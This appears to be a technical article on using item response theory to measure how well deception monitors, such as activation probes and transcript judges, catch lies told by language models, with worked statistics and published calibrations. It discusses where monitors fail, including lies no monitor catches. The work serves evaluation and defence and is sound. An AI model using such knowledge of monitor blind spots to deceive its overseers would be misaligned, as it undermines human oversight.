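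When θ is far below b, the pair model predicts that the monitor will flag the honest answer much more often than the lie, but a monitor with no relevant skill ought to guess. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* (2019) questions more broadly whether IRT suits tasks that mark answers as correct against an underlying truth, and extends signal detection theory to cover them instead. For monitors, one fix is to replace θ − b with a quantity that can't be negative, such as exp(θ − b), so that predicted performance never falls below chance. But some real monitors do score below chance, as the flattery contrast did on the knowledge report, and only the original form of the model can describe them.

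### What happened when psychologists separated skill from bias

Studies of people show why the separation is worthwhile. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis covering 24,483 judges, found that people classified 54% of statements correctly, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. If we treat the last two rates as the verdicts of one average judge on one average pair, then θ − b = 0.33, which means the judges distinguished lies from truths only slightly, and t + e = −0.28, which means they leaned towards belief.

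*Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (Bond and DePaulo, 2008) is a meta-analysis of how much people differ in four quantities, which correspond closely to the parameters of the pair model. Judge ability is the percentage of speakers a judge classifies correctly, and judge credulity is the percentage the judge believes. Sender detectability is the percentage of judges who classify a speaker correctly, and sender credibility is the percentage who believe the speaker.

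Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, report that the meta-analysis covered 247 samples, with 12,704 judges and 6,060 senders. They tested its conclusion in two studies. In the first, 123 English speakers in Australia judged 12 recordings of people speaking German. The team expected differences in skill to appear when judges could not understand the words. In the second, 117 people in Germany judged 18 recordings in their own language.

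The table gives each quantity's reliability as coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently a score reflects a stable difference. Zero means pure noise, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

| Quantity | Pair-model counterpart | Bond and DePaulo | Law, study 1 | Law, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ability | θ | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Judge credulity | −t | 0.43 | −0.25 | 0.29 |
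| Sender detectability | −b | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Sender credibility | −e | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Bond and DePaulo concluded that people differ very little in their ability to detect lies, and that a verdict depends mainly on the judge's credulity and on the speaker. Law and colleagues agreed. Average accuracy was 45.4% in their first study, significantly below chance, and 55.7% in their second, slightly above it. In the first study, judges' accuracy was not significantly related to their intelligence, personality or emotional skill after correction for the number of tests.

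The contrast in the table partly reflects test length. Each judge's score is based on 12 or 18 recordings, whereas each recording's score is based on more than a hundred judges. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with test length, can adjust for this difference. With as many recordings as there were judges, the reliability of judge ability would rise from 0.15 to about 0.64 in the first study and from 0.03 to about 0.17 in the second. Both are still below the senders' values, but the first no longer looks like pure noise.

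Another piece of evidence is also weaker than it appears. If some people are better lie detectors, one might expect those who do well on lies to do well on truths too. Bond and DePaulo found a correlation of −0.09 between the two, and Law and colleagues found 0.18 and −0.14. But readiness to suspect people improves accuracy on lies and reduces it on truths, which pulls the correlation down. In the pair model, if skill and readiness are independent, the covariance between the two log odds of success is

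Var(θ)/4 − Var(t).

The correlation is zero whenever the spread in readiness to flag is half the spread in skill, so a correlation near zero doesn't rule out differences in skill.

Law and colleagues acknowledge that only one speaker in their studies both lied and told the truth, so these studies also had the single-transcript problem. If a speaker appears only as a liar, the percentage of judges who are right about them is 100 minus the percentage who believe them. Detectability and credibility then come from the same verdicts, so these studies can't show which of the two matters more.

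Other researchers objected to the 2008 finding on different grounds. *Methodological Issues in Meta-Analyzing Standard Deviations* (2008) addressed the statistics, and Bond and DePaulo replied to it and to a separate comment by O'Sullivan. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008) showed students and law-enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons to find exceptional individuals. Two correctional officers, whom he identified as experts, were over 80% accurate in the first of two assessments. Rare experts could exist even if most people differ little in ability, and neither of Law and colleagues' studies sampled law-enforcement officers.

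ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, argue that explicit verdicts conceal what people notice, because calling someone a liar has social costs. In one experiment they cite, people felt less comfortable and more suspicious after talking with a friend whom the researchers had told to lie, yet their explicit verdicts were no better than chance. The evidence for such indirect detection is modest, and ten Brinke and colleagues concede that some of the effects are small. They also expect higher stakes to change both accuracy and bias, so an experiment that raises the stakes needs to measure the two separately.

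The human result doesn't imply that deception monitors are similar to one another in skill. Their scores on the same dataset often differ far more than human judges' scores do, and many monitors have access to activations or written reasoning that no human judge in these studies had. But the objection about explicit verdicts applies to monitors in much the same way. The probe that ranked Llama's knowledge-report answers well flagged none of the lies, so a matrix of verdicts would have left out nearly everything it detected.

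### Making the monitor choose between answers

Jeckeln and colleagues dealt with response bias by asking participants to pick the odd one out of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, so that there was no "same" or "different" answer to favour. They used a face-recognition network to choose sets in which the two people looked alike and the two photographs of the same person looked different. They also randomised the positions of the photographs.

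A group of 197 students completed all 225 items. Individual accuracy ranged from 37% to 89%, where guessing gives 33%, and the share of students who answered an item correctly ranged from 17% to 97%. In a Rasch model, item difficulty ranged from −3.81 to 1.67 and student ability from −1.53 to 1.29. Some items were therefore well below the weakest student's ability, and a few were above the strongest student's.

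The group also tested 56 employees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on 150 of the items. Ability estimates from a model fitted to the students correlated at 0.99 with those from a model fitted to the employees. This is weaker evidence that the model generalizes than it seems, because a Rasch model ranks people who answer the same items by their total scores, so almost any two sets of item difficulties would rank the employees in the same order.

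An analyst can get a similar forced choice from a matched pair without running the monitor again. Keep only the pairs in which the monitor flags exactly one answer, and count how often that answer is the lie. If the two verdicts are independent given the parameters, the pair model implies that

P(the flagged answer is the lie) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

This is the Rasch model, and it no longer contains t or e. In the earlier example, the result is 88% at all three values of t. However, this method discards every pair in which the monitor flags both answers or neither, which is 39% of pairs when t is 0 and half of them when t is 1 or −1.

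Raw scores avoid most of that loss. The analyst records a success if the lie scores higher than its honest partner, so no threshold is needed and every pair has a result unless the scores tie. A judge that reads transcripts could instead see both answers and choose the lie. The answers should then be shown in random order or in both orders.

Forced choice does not measure readiness to flag, which matters in use because a deployed monitor usually sees one transcript and must decide whether to flag it. Jeckeln and colleagues say that researchers still need to verify how well their test predicts performance on ordinary face-matching tasks. Among the 56 employees, scores on the test correlated only moderately (0.45) with scores on each of two such tasks. A developer who measures skill by forced choice should therefore measure readiness separately, on single transcripts.

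### Using continuous scores

Monitors produce scores on different scales, such as a probe's projection or a judge's rating from 0 to 10. Several methods can bring these scores into an IRT model, each with different assumptions.

One approach is to give each monitor its own threshold and record its verdicts. The Youden index, J, is the share of lies the monitor flags minus the share of honest answers it flags, and the analyst picks the threshold that makes J largest. In the worked example, J is 0.46 at t = 0 and 0.38 at t = 1 or −1, so the analyst picks t = 0. This makes monitors more comparable, provided the analyst sets the thresholds on separate transcripts that resemble the test. It doesn't remove differences between pairs in how suspicious they look. The chosen threshold may also produce too many false alarms to be usable in practice. In the example, the monitor flags 27% of honest answers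 at t = 0, far above a strict false-alarm limit.

Recording only verdicts also loses detail. If scores follow a normal distribution, recording only whether each one is above or below the centre keeps about 64% of the information about their average, and a cutoff further from the centre keeps less.

Fractional-response IRT puts a number between 0 and 1 where the model would normally have a yes or no. If q is the monitor's stated probability that an answer is a lie and μ is the probability the model predicts, the answer contributes

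q log μ + (1 − q) log(1 − μ)

to the quantity that the fitting procedure maximises. In the simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fractional responses gave more precise estimates. Adding 50 respondents with probabilities to 100 with binary answers improved item estimates slightly more than adding 100 with binary answers. The simulated probabilities were less noisy than binary answers by design and had the same expected value, so real scores may help less.

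The equal-expectation assumption is a serious one for deception monitors. Suppose one monitor gives every lie 0.9 and every honest answer 0.1, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both rank every lie above every honest answer, but a fractional model would rate the first as far more skilled because the gap between its two scores is 4.4 in log odds, compared with 0.8 for the second. A judge's "8 out of 10" also isn't necessarily an 80% probability, and a probe's projection only becomes a probability after it is converted with a fitted curve.

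Real data show a related effect. In the fractional-response study, Takayama and Shimizu combined two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results that had 22 language models in common. One recorded the probability each model gave the correct option, and the other recorded whether the model's answer was correct. The binary records tended to give higher ability estimates. When Takayama and Shimizu treated each model's most likely option as its answer, average accuracy on the first leaderboard came much closer to that on the second. Mixing some monitors' probabilities with other monitors' verdicts could produce the same artificial gap in estimated ability.

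Continuous IRT models specify a distribution for the score itself. Balkır and colleagues use a normal distribution whose mean μ follows the usual logistic curve and whose variance is kμ(1 − μ). When k = 1, the scores vary as much as binary answers would, and when k = 0.25, each score gives roughly as much information as four binary answers. Their estimates of k were below 0.5 for eight of nine combinations of dataset and metric. These were quality scores for summaries, translations and other generated text, so k could be quite different for deception scores.

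Other continuous models use the Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. *$\beta^{4}$-IRT* (2023) is one such model, and it estimates difficulty and discrimination from continuous responses. Balkır and colleagues point out that Beta models can't accept scores of exactly 0 or 1 without an adjustment. A judge that often answers 0 or 10 would often produce these scores when its ratings are rescaled, so treating the ratings as ordered categories would be more natural.

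For a varied pool of monitors, the safest starting point is to record which answer in each matched pair scored higher, because that result doesn't change if a developer rescales the scores or moves the threshold. Fractional and continuous models are better suited to monitors whose scores come from the same procedure, such as one judge prompt run on several language models. Even then, the analyst should check whether the ranking stays the same under a different rescaling. Estimating readiness to flag still requires verdicts at a stated threshold, so the data file should keep the raw score, threshold, label and pair number for every transcript.

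## Fitting difficulty, discrimination and skill on one scale

Once the response matrix is ready, the analyst chooses a model and estimates its parameters. The Rasch model gives every item the same curve, shifted left or right by its difficulty, but real items rarely share one curve shape. Strong monitors may catch one lie almost every time and weak monitors almost never, while another lie may fool both about equally often. The examples here assume that each cell records a success or a failure, such as whether the monitor scored a lie above its matched honest partner.

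### What discrimination and guessing do to the curve

The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination, a, as well as a difficulty:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

A monitor whose skill equals the difficulty b succeeds half the time. The discrimination a controls how quickly the chance of success changes as skill moves away from b, and the slope of the curve at b is a/4.

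| Skill minus difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

Discrimination also affects how responses are combined into a skill estimate. Under the Rasch model, if every monitor judges every item, only the number of correct responses matters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that the two-parameter model weights each correct response by the item's discrimination. Suppose three items have discriminations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. A monitor that gets only the last one right has a weighted score of 2, so it ranks above a monitor that gets only the other two right and scores 1. This weighting is sensible if the discriminations are accurate, but it makes the ranking worse if they are mostly noise.

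Weighting also changes ability estimates in real data. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu plotted language models' estimated ability on a government and politics test against the average probability each model gave the correct answer. Models with similar averages fell into separate bands of estimated ability, and most models in the upper band were derived from Mistral.

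The three-parameter model adds a floor, c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

On a question with four options, c would be about 0.25, because a student who knows nothing still picks the right answer one time in four. Setting c to 0.5 doesn't work for verdicts on single transcripts, even though there are only two options, "honest" and "lie". An unskilled monitor that flags 10% of everything correctly judges about 10% of lies and 90% of honest answers. Its floor depends on how often it flags, which c can't capture because it is a property of the item. A curve with a floor of 0.5 also can't describe monitors that score below chance.

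Matched pairs suit the model better because a monitor that guesses will rank the lie higher half the time, whatever its threshold. An analyst could therefore fix the guessing parameter c at 0.5 for every pair, if no monitor in the pool systematically scores below chance.

Estimating a separate floor for each item takes more data than a pool of monitors is likely to provide. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared models of increasing complexity on their 192 language models, using AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The three-parameter model improved AIC on only one of eight benchmarks, where they suspect that lenient grading of some items acted as a floor. A four-parameter model, which also lowers the ceiling to allow for slips, did not improve AIC on any benchmark. On several, it fitted worse than the three-parameter model. Since the three-parameter model is a special case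 of the four-parameter one, the fitting procedure must have failed to find the best solution.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

Responses depend on the parameters only through a(θ − b), so many sets of values fit equally well. The zero was already arbitrary in the Rasch model, and here the unit is too: doubling every skill and difficulty while halving every discrimination changes no prediction. In general, for any m and any positive s, an analyst can replace

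θ with (θ − m)/s, b with (b − m)/s, and a with sa.

Without a rule that fixes m and s, the software has no unique answer to find. (In the Rasch model, the slope of 1 already fixes the unit, so only the zero is free.)

The usual rule sets the mean of the pool's skills to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. A skill of 1 then means one standard deviation above that pool's average. If another team applies the same rule to a stronger pool, a monitor with a skill of 1 there may be much better. Researchers can instead fix the scale through the items. In some of their simulations, Takayama and Shimizu set the items' average intercept and average log slope to zero. This approach suits a test that researchers will use for years, because adding new monitors doesn't change the scale.

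The direction of the scale must also be fixed, because reversing the sign of every skill, difficulty and discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts usually fix it by requiring discriminations to be positive. They should also check the formula behind any published value, because conventions differ. For example, Takayama and Shimizu multiply a by 1.702, an old convention that brings the logistic curve close to the cumulative normal curve, so their discriminations are smaller by that factor than the ones in the formula above.

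Stanford AIMS Lab raises a deeper objection to the unit of skill. In the two-parameter model, the gap between two monitors' log odds of a correct answer on an item equals the item's discrimination, a, times the gap in their skill. One unit of skill therefore changes the log odds more on some items than on others. The order of two monitors is the same on every item, but a claim that one gap in skill is twice another depends on the model's assumed form. If the Rasch model fits, one unit of skill changes the log odds by the same amount on every item.

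### Marginal maximum likelihood, step by step

Calibration means estimating the item parameters from a pool of monitors. Takayama and Shimizu use the most direct method, which is to update the skills with the item parameters held fixed, update the item parameters with the skills held fixed, restore the chosen zero and unit of the scale, and repeat. They warn that this procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best.

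Marginal maximum likelihood treats each monitor's skill as a draw from a distribution, usually the standard normal, which also fixes the zero and the unit. If xⱼ is 1 when a monitor gets item j right and 0 otherwise, the probability of its whole row of responses is

L = ∫ ∏ⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^xⱼ (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1 − xⱼ) φ(θ) dθ,

where φ is the normal density. The procedure looks for the item parameters that make the product of L over all monitors as large as possible:

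1. Replace the normal curve with a grid of skill values, each with a weight, and choose starting values for every a and b.
2. For each monitor, calculate the probability of its row at every grid value, multiply by the weight, and rescale the results to add up to 1. They show how likely the monitor is to have each skill.
3. For each item, add up these probabilities over all monitors, then over only those that got the item right. This gives an expected number of attempts and successes at every skill.
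4. Fit each item's a and b to those counts, as in a logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates stop changing.
6. Hold the items fixed and estimate each monitor's skill from its row.

An invented monitor answers three items with a = 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. It gets the two easier items right and the hardest one wrong. On a coarse skill grid of −1, 0 and 1, the probabilities of this row are 0.118, 0.267 and 0.322. Weighting by the normal curve and rescaling turns these into 13%, 50% and 37%. Step 3 therefore counts the monitor as 0.13 of a respondent at a skill of −1, 0.50 at 0 and 0.37 at 1. The row itself is most probable at a skill of 1, but the normal curve pulls the estimate towards the average, so the most likely skill is 0. With hundreds of items, this pull becomes negligible.

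### Bayesian fitting

A Bayesian analyst gives every unknown, including the item parameters, a prior distribution. Reasonable starting priors are a standard normal for skill, a wider normal for difficulty and a log-normal for discrimination, which keeps discrimination positive. Before fitting, the analyst can simulate response matrices from these priors and check that they look plausible. The software then combines the priors with the real responses into a posterior distribution, which shows the range of credible parameter values.

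Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples this distribution with a long random walk that spends more time at more probable values. The analyst starts several walks in different places and checks that they give similar results. Variational inference instead finds the closest match within a family of simpler distributions. It is much faster, which helps when there are many matrices to fit. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), for instance, fitted one-, two- and three-parameter models to 53 matrices and used variational inference for the one-parameter fits.

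For a small pool, the main benefit of fitting items and skill together is that uncertainty about the items carries over into the estimates of skill. A two-stage analysis can lose this uncertainty. *FIBER*, for example, treats its fitted item and detector parameters as exactly known in later calculations, and acknowledges that its final probabilities leave out the uncertainty in them.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural-network estimator in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the scalable ones could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a normal distribution. A pool of monitors is likely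 to be small and to have non-normal abilities, with a cluster of probes near chance and a few strong judges far above them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used marginal maximum likelihood on benchmarks with up to 1,318 items, so speed is not a concern for a matrix of 30 monitors and 1,000 items, and there is little reason to take the risks of a faster method.

### Separating skill from an easy test

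Suppose that monitor A succeeds on 90% of items with a difficulty of −1.5, while monitor B succeeds on 60% of items with a difficulty of 1. All the items have a discrimination of 1. Turning each percentage into log odds and adding the difficulty gives the skills:

θ for A = −1.5 + ln(0.9/0.1) = −1.5 + 2.20 = 0.70

θ for B = 1 + ln(0.6/0.4) = 1 + 0.41 = 1.41

B is the better monitor despite its lower score. The model predicts that B would succeed on 95% of A's items, while A would succeed on 42% of B's.

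This reasoning assumes that we already know the difficulties on a common scale, and we can't work them out from the two percentages. B ranks ahead of A only if its items are more than 1.79 units harder than A's, which is the difference between the two monitors' log odds. If B's items were only 1 unit harder, A would rank ahead with the same percentages.

The link has to come from shared data, such as both monitors' judgments of a set of anchor items or a third monitor's judgments of both item sets. Suppose monitor C succeeds on 82% of A's items and 27% of B's. Its log odds of success are 1.5 and −1, so B's items are 2.5 logits harder, as the example assumed.

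Errors in the link add to the errors in A's and B's scores. With 200 items in each set, B's lead of 0.71 has a standard error of about 0.37 if C is the only link. Nine monitors like C would reduce the standard error to 0.29. Even with no error in the link, it would be 0.28, because the scores of A and B are uncertain.

A single linking monitor can also mislead if monitors have different strengths. Between the two validation sets from *Aletheia's Quest*, d′ fell by 2.29 from Iris to Notus for the baseline judge, but by only 0.88 for EleutherAI's black-box entry. Linking the sets through the baseline judge would therefore make Notus look much harder relative to Iris than linking them through EleutherAI's entry. Using several linking monitors of different kinds makes such disagreements visible.

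Software won't necessarily warn the analyst that a link is missing. If one group of monitors judged only set X and another judged only set Y, marginal maximum likelihood still returns difficulties for both sets on what looks like one scale, because it assumes that the two groups have the same distribution of skill. Before fitting, the analyst should check that shared items or monitors connect every part of the matrix.

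Anchor items work only if both groups answer them under the same conditions. The two leaderboards that Takayama and Shimizu combined used the same questions but different prompts and response formats. With the item parameters held fixed, the gap between a model's two ability estimates still varied in size and direction across models and subjects. An anchor transcript for deception monitors should likewise have the same context, hidden prompts and scoring rule every time.

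### Two published calibrations

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, treated 14 AI-text detectors as respondents and 32,000 texts as items. Half the texts were scientific abstracts, short stories, news articles, and restaurant and shop reviews written by people. Four language models wrote the other half by continuing from the first 30 words of human texts. They converted detector scores into verdicts using the threshold that maximised the Youden index on the benchmark, and recorded whether each verdict was correct. Accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 65.6%, so even the best detectors did poorly.

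The group then fitted a two-parameter model in which skill, difficulty and discrimination each have several dimensions:

P(correct) = σ(α · (θ − β)).

Here α, θ and β are lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The group used hierarchical priors, whose centres and spreads are estimated from the data, and fitted the model by variational inference. It tried 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 dimensions and chose 5, based on how well each version predicted held-out responses and how easy it was to interpret.

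To build a smaller benchmark, Zhao and colleagues grouped the texts into 12 clusters by their fitted parameters and kept the 174 nearest each centre, for a total of 2,088 texts (6.5% of the full set). The detectors' accuracies on this subset followed much the same pattern as on the full set, though several were higher. This is a weak test, because the subset was chosen using the same detectors' verdicts. Zhao and colleagues say that the subset's value for new detectors remains to be investigated. A random sample of 2,088 texts would also be a strong alternative, since each accuracy would have a standard error of only about 1.1 percentage points and no upward bias.

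Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had many more respondents. They collected one response per item from up to 192 language models, with randomness turned off. They dropped items that had no valid answers or that every model answered the same way, leaving 5,067 of 5,255. They then fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of the eight benchmarks by marginal maximum likelihood.

Even this pool gave unstable discrimination estimates. The group split the models into two random halves, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items retained only 28% of their discrimination in the other half, averaged over ten splits. On HarmBench they retained 38%. Items with the highest estimates tend to be ones whose estimates are too high by chance, and chance had a large effect with fewer than 100 models in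 each half.

The group then added a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on each item's intercept, which pull extreme estimates towards more typical values. Retention rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

These gains are encouraging, but retention alone can't show that a prior is good. A prior strong enough to make all discriminations equal would give 100% retention and remove all information about which items discriminate well. This is less of a worry here because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged. Their random halves also contained closely related models, since 36 of the 192 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Keeping each family in one half would be a harder test.

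### What 14 detectors can support

The precision of an item's difficulty depends mainly on the number of respondents. Under the Rasch model, if the monitors' skills were known exactly, the standard error of b would be

SE(b) = 1/√(Σ p(1 − p)),

where p is each monitor's chance of success on the item and the sum runs over monitors. The table shows the result when every monitor has the same chance.

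| Monitors | SE when p is 50% | SE when p is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 192 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

With 14 monitors, a 95% interval for an item's difficulty extends at least 1 unit either way. A monitor whose skill is at the middle of that range would have a 73% chance of success if the item's difficulty were at the bottom and a 27% chance if it were at the top. Results from 14 monitors can therefore separate very easy items from very hard ones but can't put the rest in a reliable order. Under the Rasch model with a complete matrix, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many monitors succeed on it, so all 32,000 texts share at most 13 finite difficulty values.

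Zhao and colleagues estimated ten parameters for each text from only 14 verdicts. Only six of the ten can be determined even in principle, because β affects the prediction only through its product with α. Fourteen right-or-wrong verdicts can also form only 16,384 patterns, about half the number of texts, so some texts must share a pattern. The model uses no other information about a text, so texts with the same pattern should get the same estimates however different their content. The later *FIBER* analysis, which refitted the model with 13 detectors, describes the item parameters as summaries shaped by the priors, not as uniquely identified features of the texts.

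The fourteen detectors also resemble one another. Many use scores from the same small language model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, and one detector, LRR, combines the log-likelihood and log-rank scores that two others use separately. There are therefore probably fewer than fourteen independent respondents.

A small pool of monitors can still yield good estimates of those monitors' skill if the test is long. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations with 100 respondents, the standard error of ability fell in proportion to 1/√J as the number of items, J, grew. A small pool can also yield a good estimate of a large dataset's average difficulty for those monitors. Estimates for single transcripts and claims about monitors outside the pool are much less secure.

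### Whether hundreds of probe variants help

Training a probe at every layer, with several prompts and random seeds, can produce hundreds of rows in an afternoon. How much they help depends on how often the variants make the same mistakes. If a pool of N rows contains m variants of each method, and the errors of two variants have a correlation of ρ after allowing for skill and difficulty, the rows are worth about

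N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent monitors. Suppose that 15 methods have 20 variants each. The 300 rows are worth about 63 monitors if ρ is 0.2, 29 if it is 0.5 and 19 if it is 0.8. The analyst can estimate ρ from the fitted model by subtracting the predicted chance of success from each response and correlating what remains between variants. The formula treats different methods as unrelated, so the true number may be lower still.

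Including many variants of one method can also distort the scale. If 280 of 300 rows are probes, a lie that probes miss will look hard even if every judge catches it. Items on which probes and judges differ may get high discriminations, and "skill" may then measure how closely a detector resembles the better probes. Giving each method the same total weight, however many variants it has, reduces the problem.

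Researchers could enlarge the pool of monitors that read transcripts by running a judge prompt on many language models, which would bring more variety than changing the layer of a probe. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one service to reach all 192 models in their study, which came from more than 30 developers. However, the measured skill would belong to the prompt and the language model together. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about AI agents, whose estimated ability partly reflects the software around the model. Difficulties calibrated on judges also may not hold for probes.

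Adding respondents can make the estimates worse, even when the respondents are independent. Takayama and Shimizu added simulated respondents with right-or-wrong answers to 100 respondents with less noisy probability scores, and errors in the item parameters grew at first. Their method gave both kinds of response equal weight.

### Lies that every monitor misses

If no monitor catches a lie, the likelihood keeps rising as b increases, so the best estimate of the lie's difficulty is infinite. An honest answer that every monitor gets right has an estimated difficulty of minus infinity for the same reason. The estimate of discrimination, a, is also infinite if every monitor above a certain skill succeeds on an item and every monitor below it fails, because the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper. Infinite estimates of both difficulty and discrimination are more common in small pools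 of monitors.

A prior makes these estimates finite, but it also largely determines them. Suppose that 14 monitors, all with a skill of 0, miss the same lie. With a normal prior on difficulty centred on 0, the most probable value of b is 1.9 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 2.9 if it is 2. The data alone give only a lower bound on b, because the chance of all 14 monitors missing the lie is less than 5% if b is below about 1.4.

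Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items that all their models answered alike, which is reasonable for comparing those models. But in a test of deception monitors, the lies that no monitor catches may be the most important items. An analyst should keep them in the dataset, report a bound on their difficulty instead of an estimate, and try them again on new monitors.

Extra respondents may not help to estimate the difficulty, b, of items with a discrimination near zero. Difficulty is the skill at which an item's curve crosses 50%, and a nearly flat curve may cross 50% only at a very high or very low skill, or not at all. Takayama and Shimizu found a discrimination of zero for 121 of 270 high-school mathematics questions, even with data from about 6,500 models. For such items, the plain success rate is more informative than b.

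### Getting more from a small pool

The simplest remedy is to estimate fewer parameters by using a Rasch model, which has one per item and whose rankings do not depend on noisy discriminations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues preferred the two-parameter model because likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks. However, BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC, favoured the one-parameter model on seven of them. They attribute this to the size of the penalty and note that their estimated discriminations varied about tenfold. Some of that variation must be noise, because much of it did not replicate between the two halves fitted without regularisation. With 30 monitors, the case for separate discriminations is much weaker, and a sensible analysis would start with the Rasch model and add them only if they improve predictions for methods left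 out of the fit.

Split-half checks take little work and apply to any model. The analyst divides the methods into two groups, keeping all variants of a method together, then fits the model to each group separately and compares the item difficulties. With so few methods, the two halves of one split can agree by chance, so the check is worth repeating over many splits. If agreement is weak, the difficulties shouldn't guide decisions about individual items.

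Information about the items themselves can make up for missing monitors. Instead of estimating each difficulty from scratch, the analyst predicts it from features and lets the responses correct the prediction:

bⱼ = w₀ + w₁x₁ⱼ + w₂x₂ⱼ + … + eⱼ.

The x's are features of item j, the w's are weights that all items share, and e is what the features don't explain. For a lie, useful features might include which dataset it comes from, how closely its wording matches an honest answer, whether the written reasoning mentions a plan to deceive, and whether researchers trained the model to lie or told it to.

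If the features predict difficulty with a typical error of 0.5, they give as much information about an item's difficulty as 16 monitors that each have a 50% chance of success on it. A pool of 14 monitors combined with the features could then estimate difficulty about as precisely as a pool of 30 monitors without them.

Test developers already use this approach for new questions that nobody has answered. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) learns the link between features and item parameters while fitting the IRT model. Simple numerical features of the language worked as well as BERT embeddings (long lists of numbers that a language model computes from the text), which overfitted the limited calibration data. With a few dozen monitors and a few hundred lies, a short list of interpretable features is probably safer too.

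Zhou and colleagues describe items without using responses. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a question requires, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and had a language model rate 16,108 questions on each. Unlike IRT difficulties, these ratings don't change when stronger systems arrive. However, no comparable set of rubrics has been tested on lies, and the lies a researcher considers subtle may not be the ones a probe misses. Before anyone uses the features to estimate the difficulty of new lies, they should be shown to predict difficulty on a dataset left out of the fit.

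## Telling hard items from wrongly labelled ones

A high difficulty estimate means only that few monitors got an item right. The lie may be so subtle that only the best monitors catch it. The label may be wrong, so that correct verdicts are scored as errors. Or a monitor may lack the evidence it needs. For example, when Llama replies "I do not know the answer", a judge that reads only the transcript has little evidence of whether the reply is a lie, while a probe can use Llama's activations.

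An analyst would want to keep a subtle lie and correct a wrong label, so it matters which is which. The response matrix gives some clues:

| Cause | How success changes with skill |
|---|---|
| Subtle lie | Low for most monitors, then rises among the best |
| Wrong label | Falls as skill rises |
| Missing evidence | Stays near guessing for monitors without the evidence, and may rise for those with it |

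### The signature of a flipped label

A weak monitor might catch a particular lie 60% of the time, and a strong one 95% of the time. If someone mislabels the lie as "honest", every correct verdict counts as an error, and the monitors score 40% and 5%. The easy item then looks very hard, and the stronger monitor scores lower on it.

The two-parameter model describes this exactly, because

1 − σ(a(θ − b)) = σ(−a(θ − b)).

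Flipping a label reverses the sign of the discrimination a but doesn't change the difficulty b. The Rasch model can't represent a negative slope, because its slope is always 1. If the item's true difficulty is 0, the weak monitors have a skill of 0.41 and the strong ones 2.94. With equal numbers of each in the pool, the best Rasch fit to the wrongly labelled item raises its difficulty to 3.35. The model then predicts that the weak monitors succeed 5% of the time and the strong ones 40%, when the actual rates are 40% for the weak monitors and 5% for the strong ones.

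A two-parameter model that forces discriminations to be positive, for instance with a log-normal prior, hides flipped labels in much the same way. To audit labels, the analyst should let discriminations take either sign and fix the direction of the scale another way, such as with a set of items whose labels are certain.

Some label errors are harder to detect. If the supposed lie in a matched pair was an honest mistake, neither answer is a lie, and monitors that respond only to lying will rank the pair correctly about half the time, however skilled they are. The item's discrimination is then near zero, as it is when the evidence is missing.

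Flipped labels also shrink the differences between monitors. If a share ε of items have flipped labels, a monitor with a true success rate of p scores p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, so the difference between any two monitors is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 10% of labels flipped, true rates of 60% and 95% become 58% and 86%.

### Checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The quickest check is the item–total correlation, which is the correlation between success on one item and the total score. Analysts usually leave the item out of the total and call the result the item–rest correlation. A negative value suggests that the item may be wrongly labelled, but a small pool of monitors produces many false alarms. With 30 monitors, an item whose true correlation is 0.3 has roughly a 5% chance of showing a negative correlation, so 1,000 correctly labelled items like this would produce about 50 false alarms.

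The next step is to check the item's discrimination and the uncertainty of that estimate. A clearly negative value suggests that the label is flipped or that the better monitors share a mistake. A value near zero may mean that the item is ambiguous, that evidence is missing, or that there is too little data.

Residuals show which monitors caused the trouble. For a response x (1 or 0) with predicted probability P, the standardised residual is

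z = (x − P)/√(P(1 − P)).

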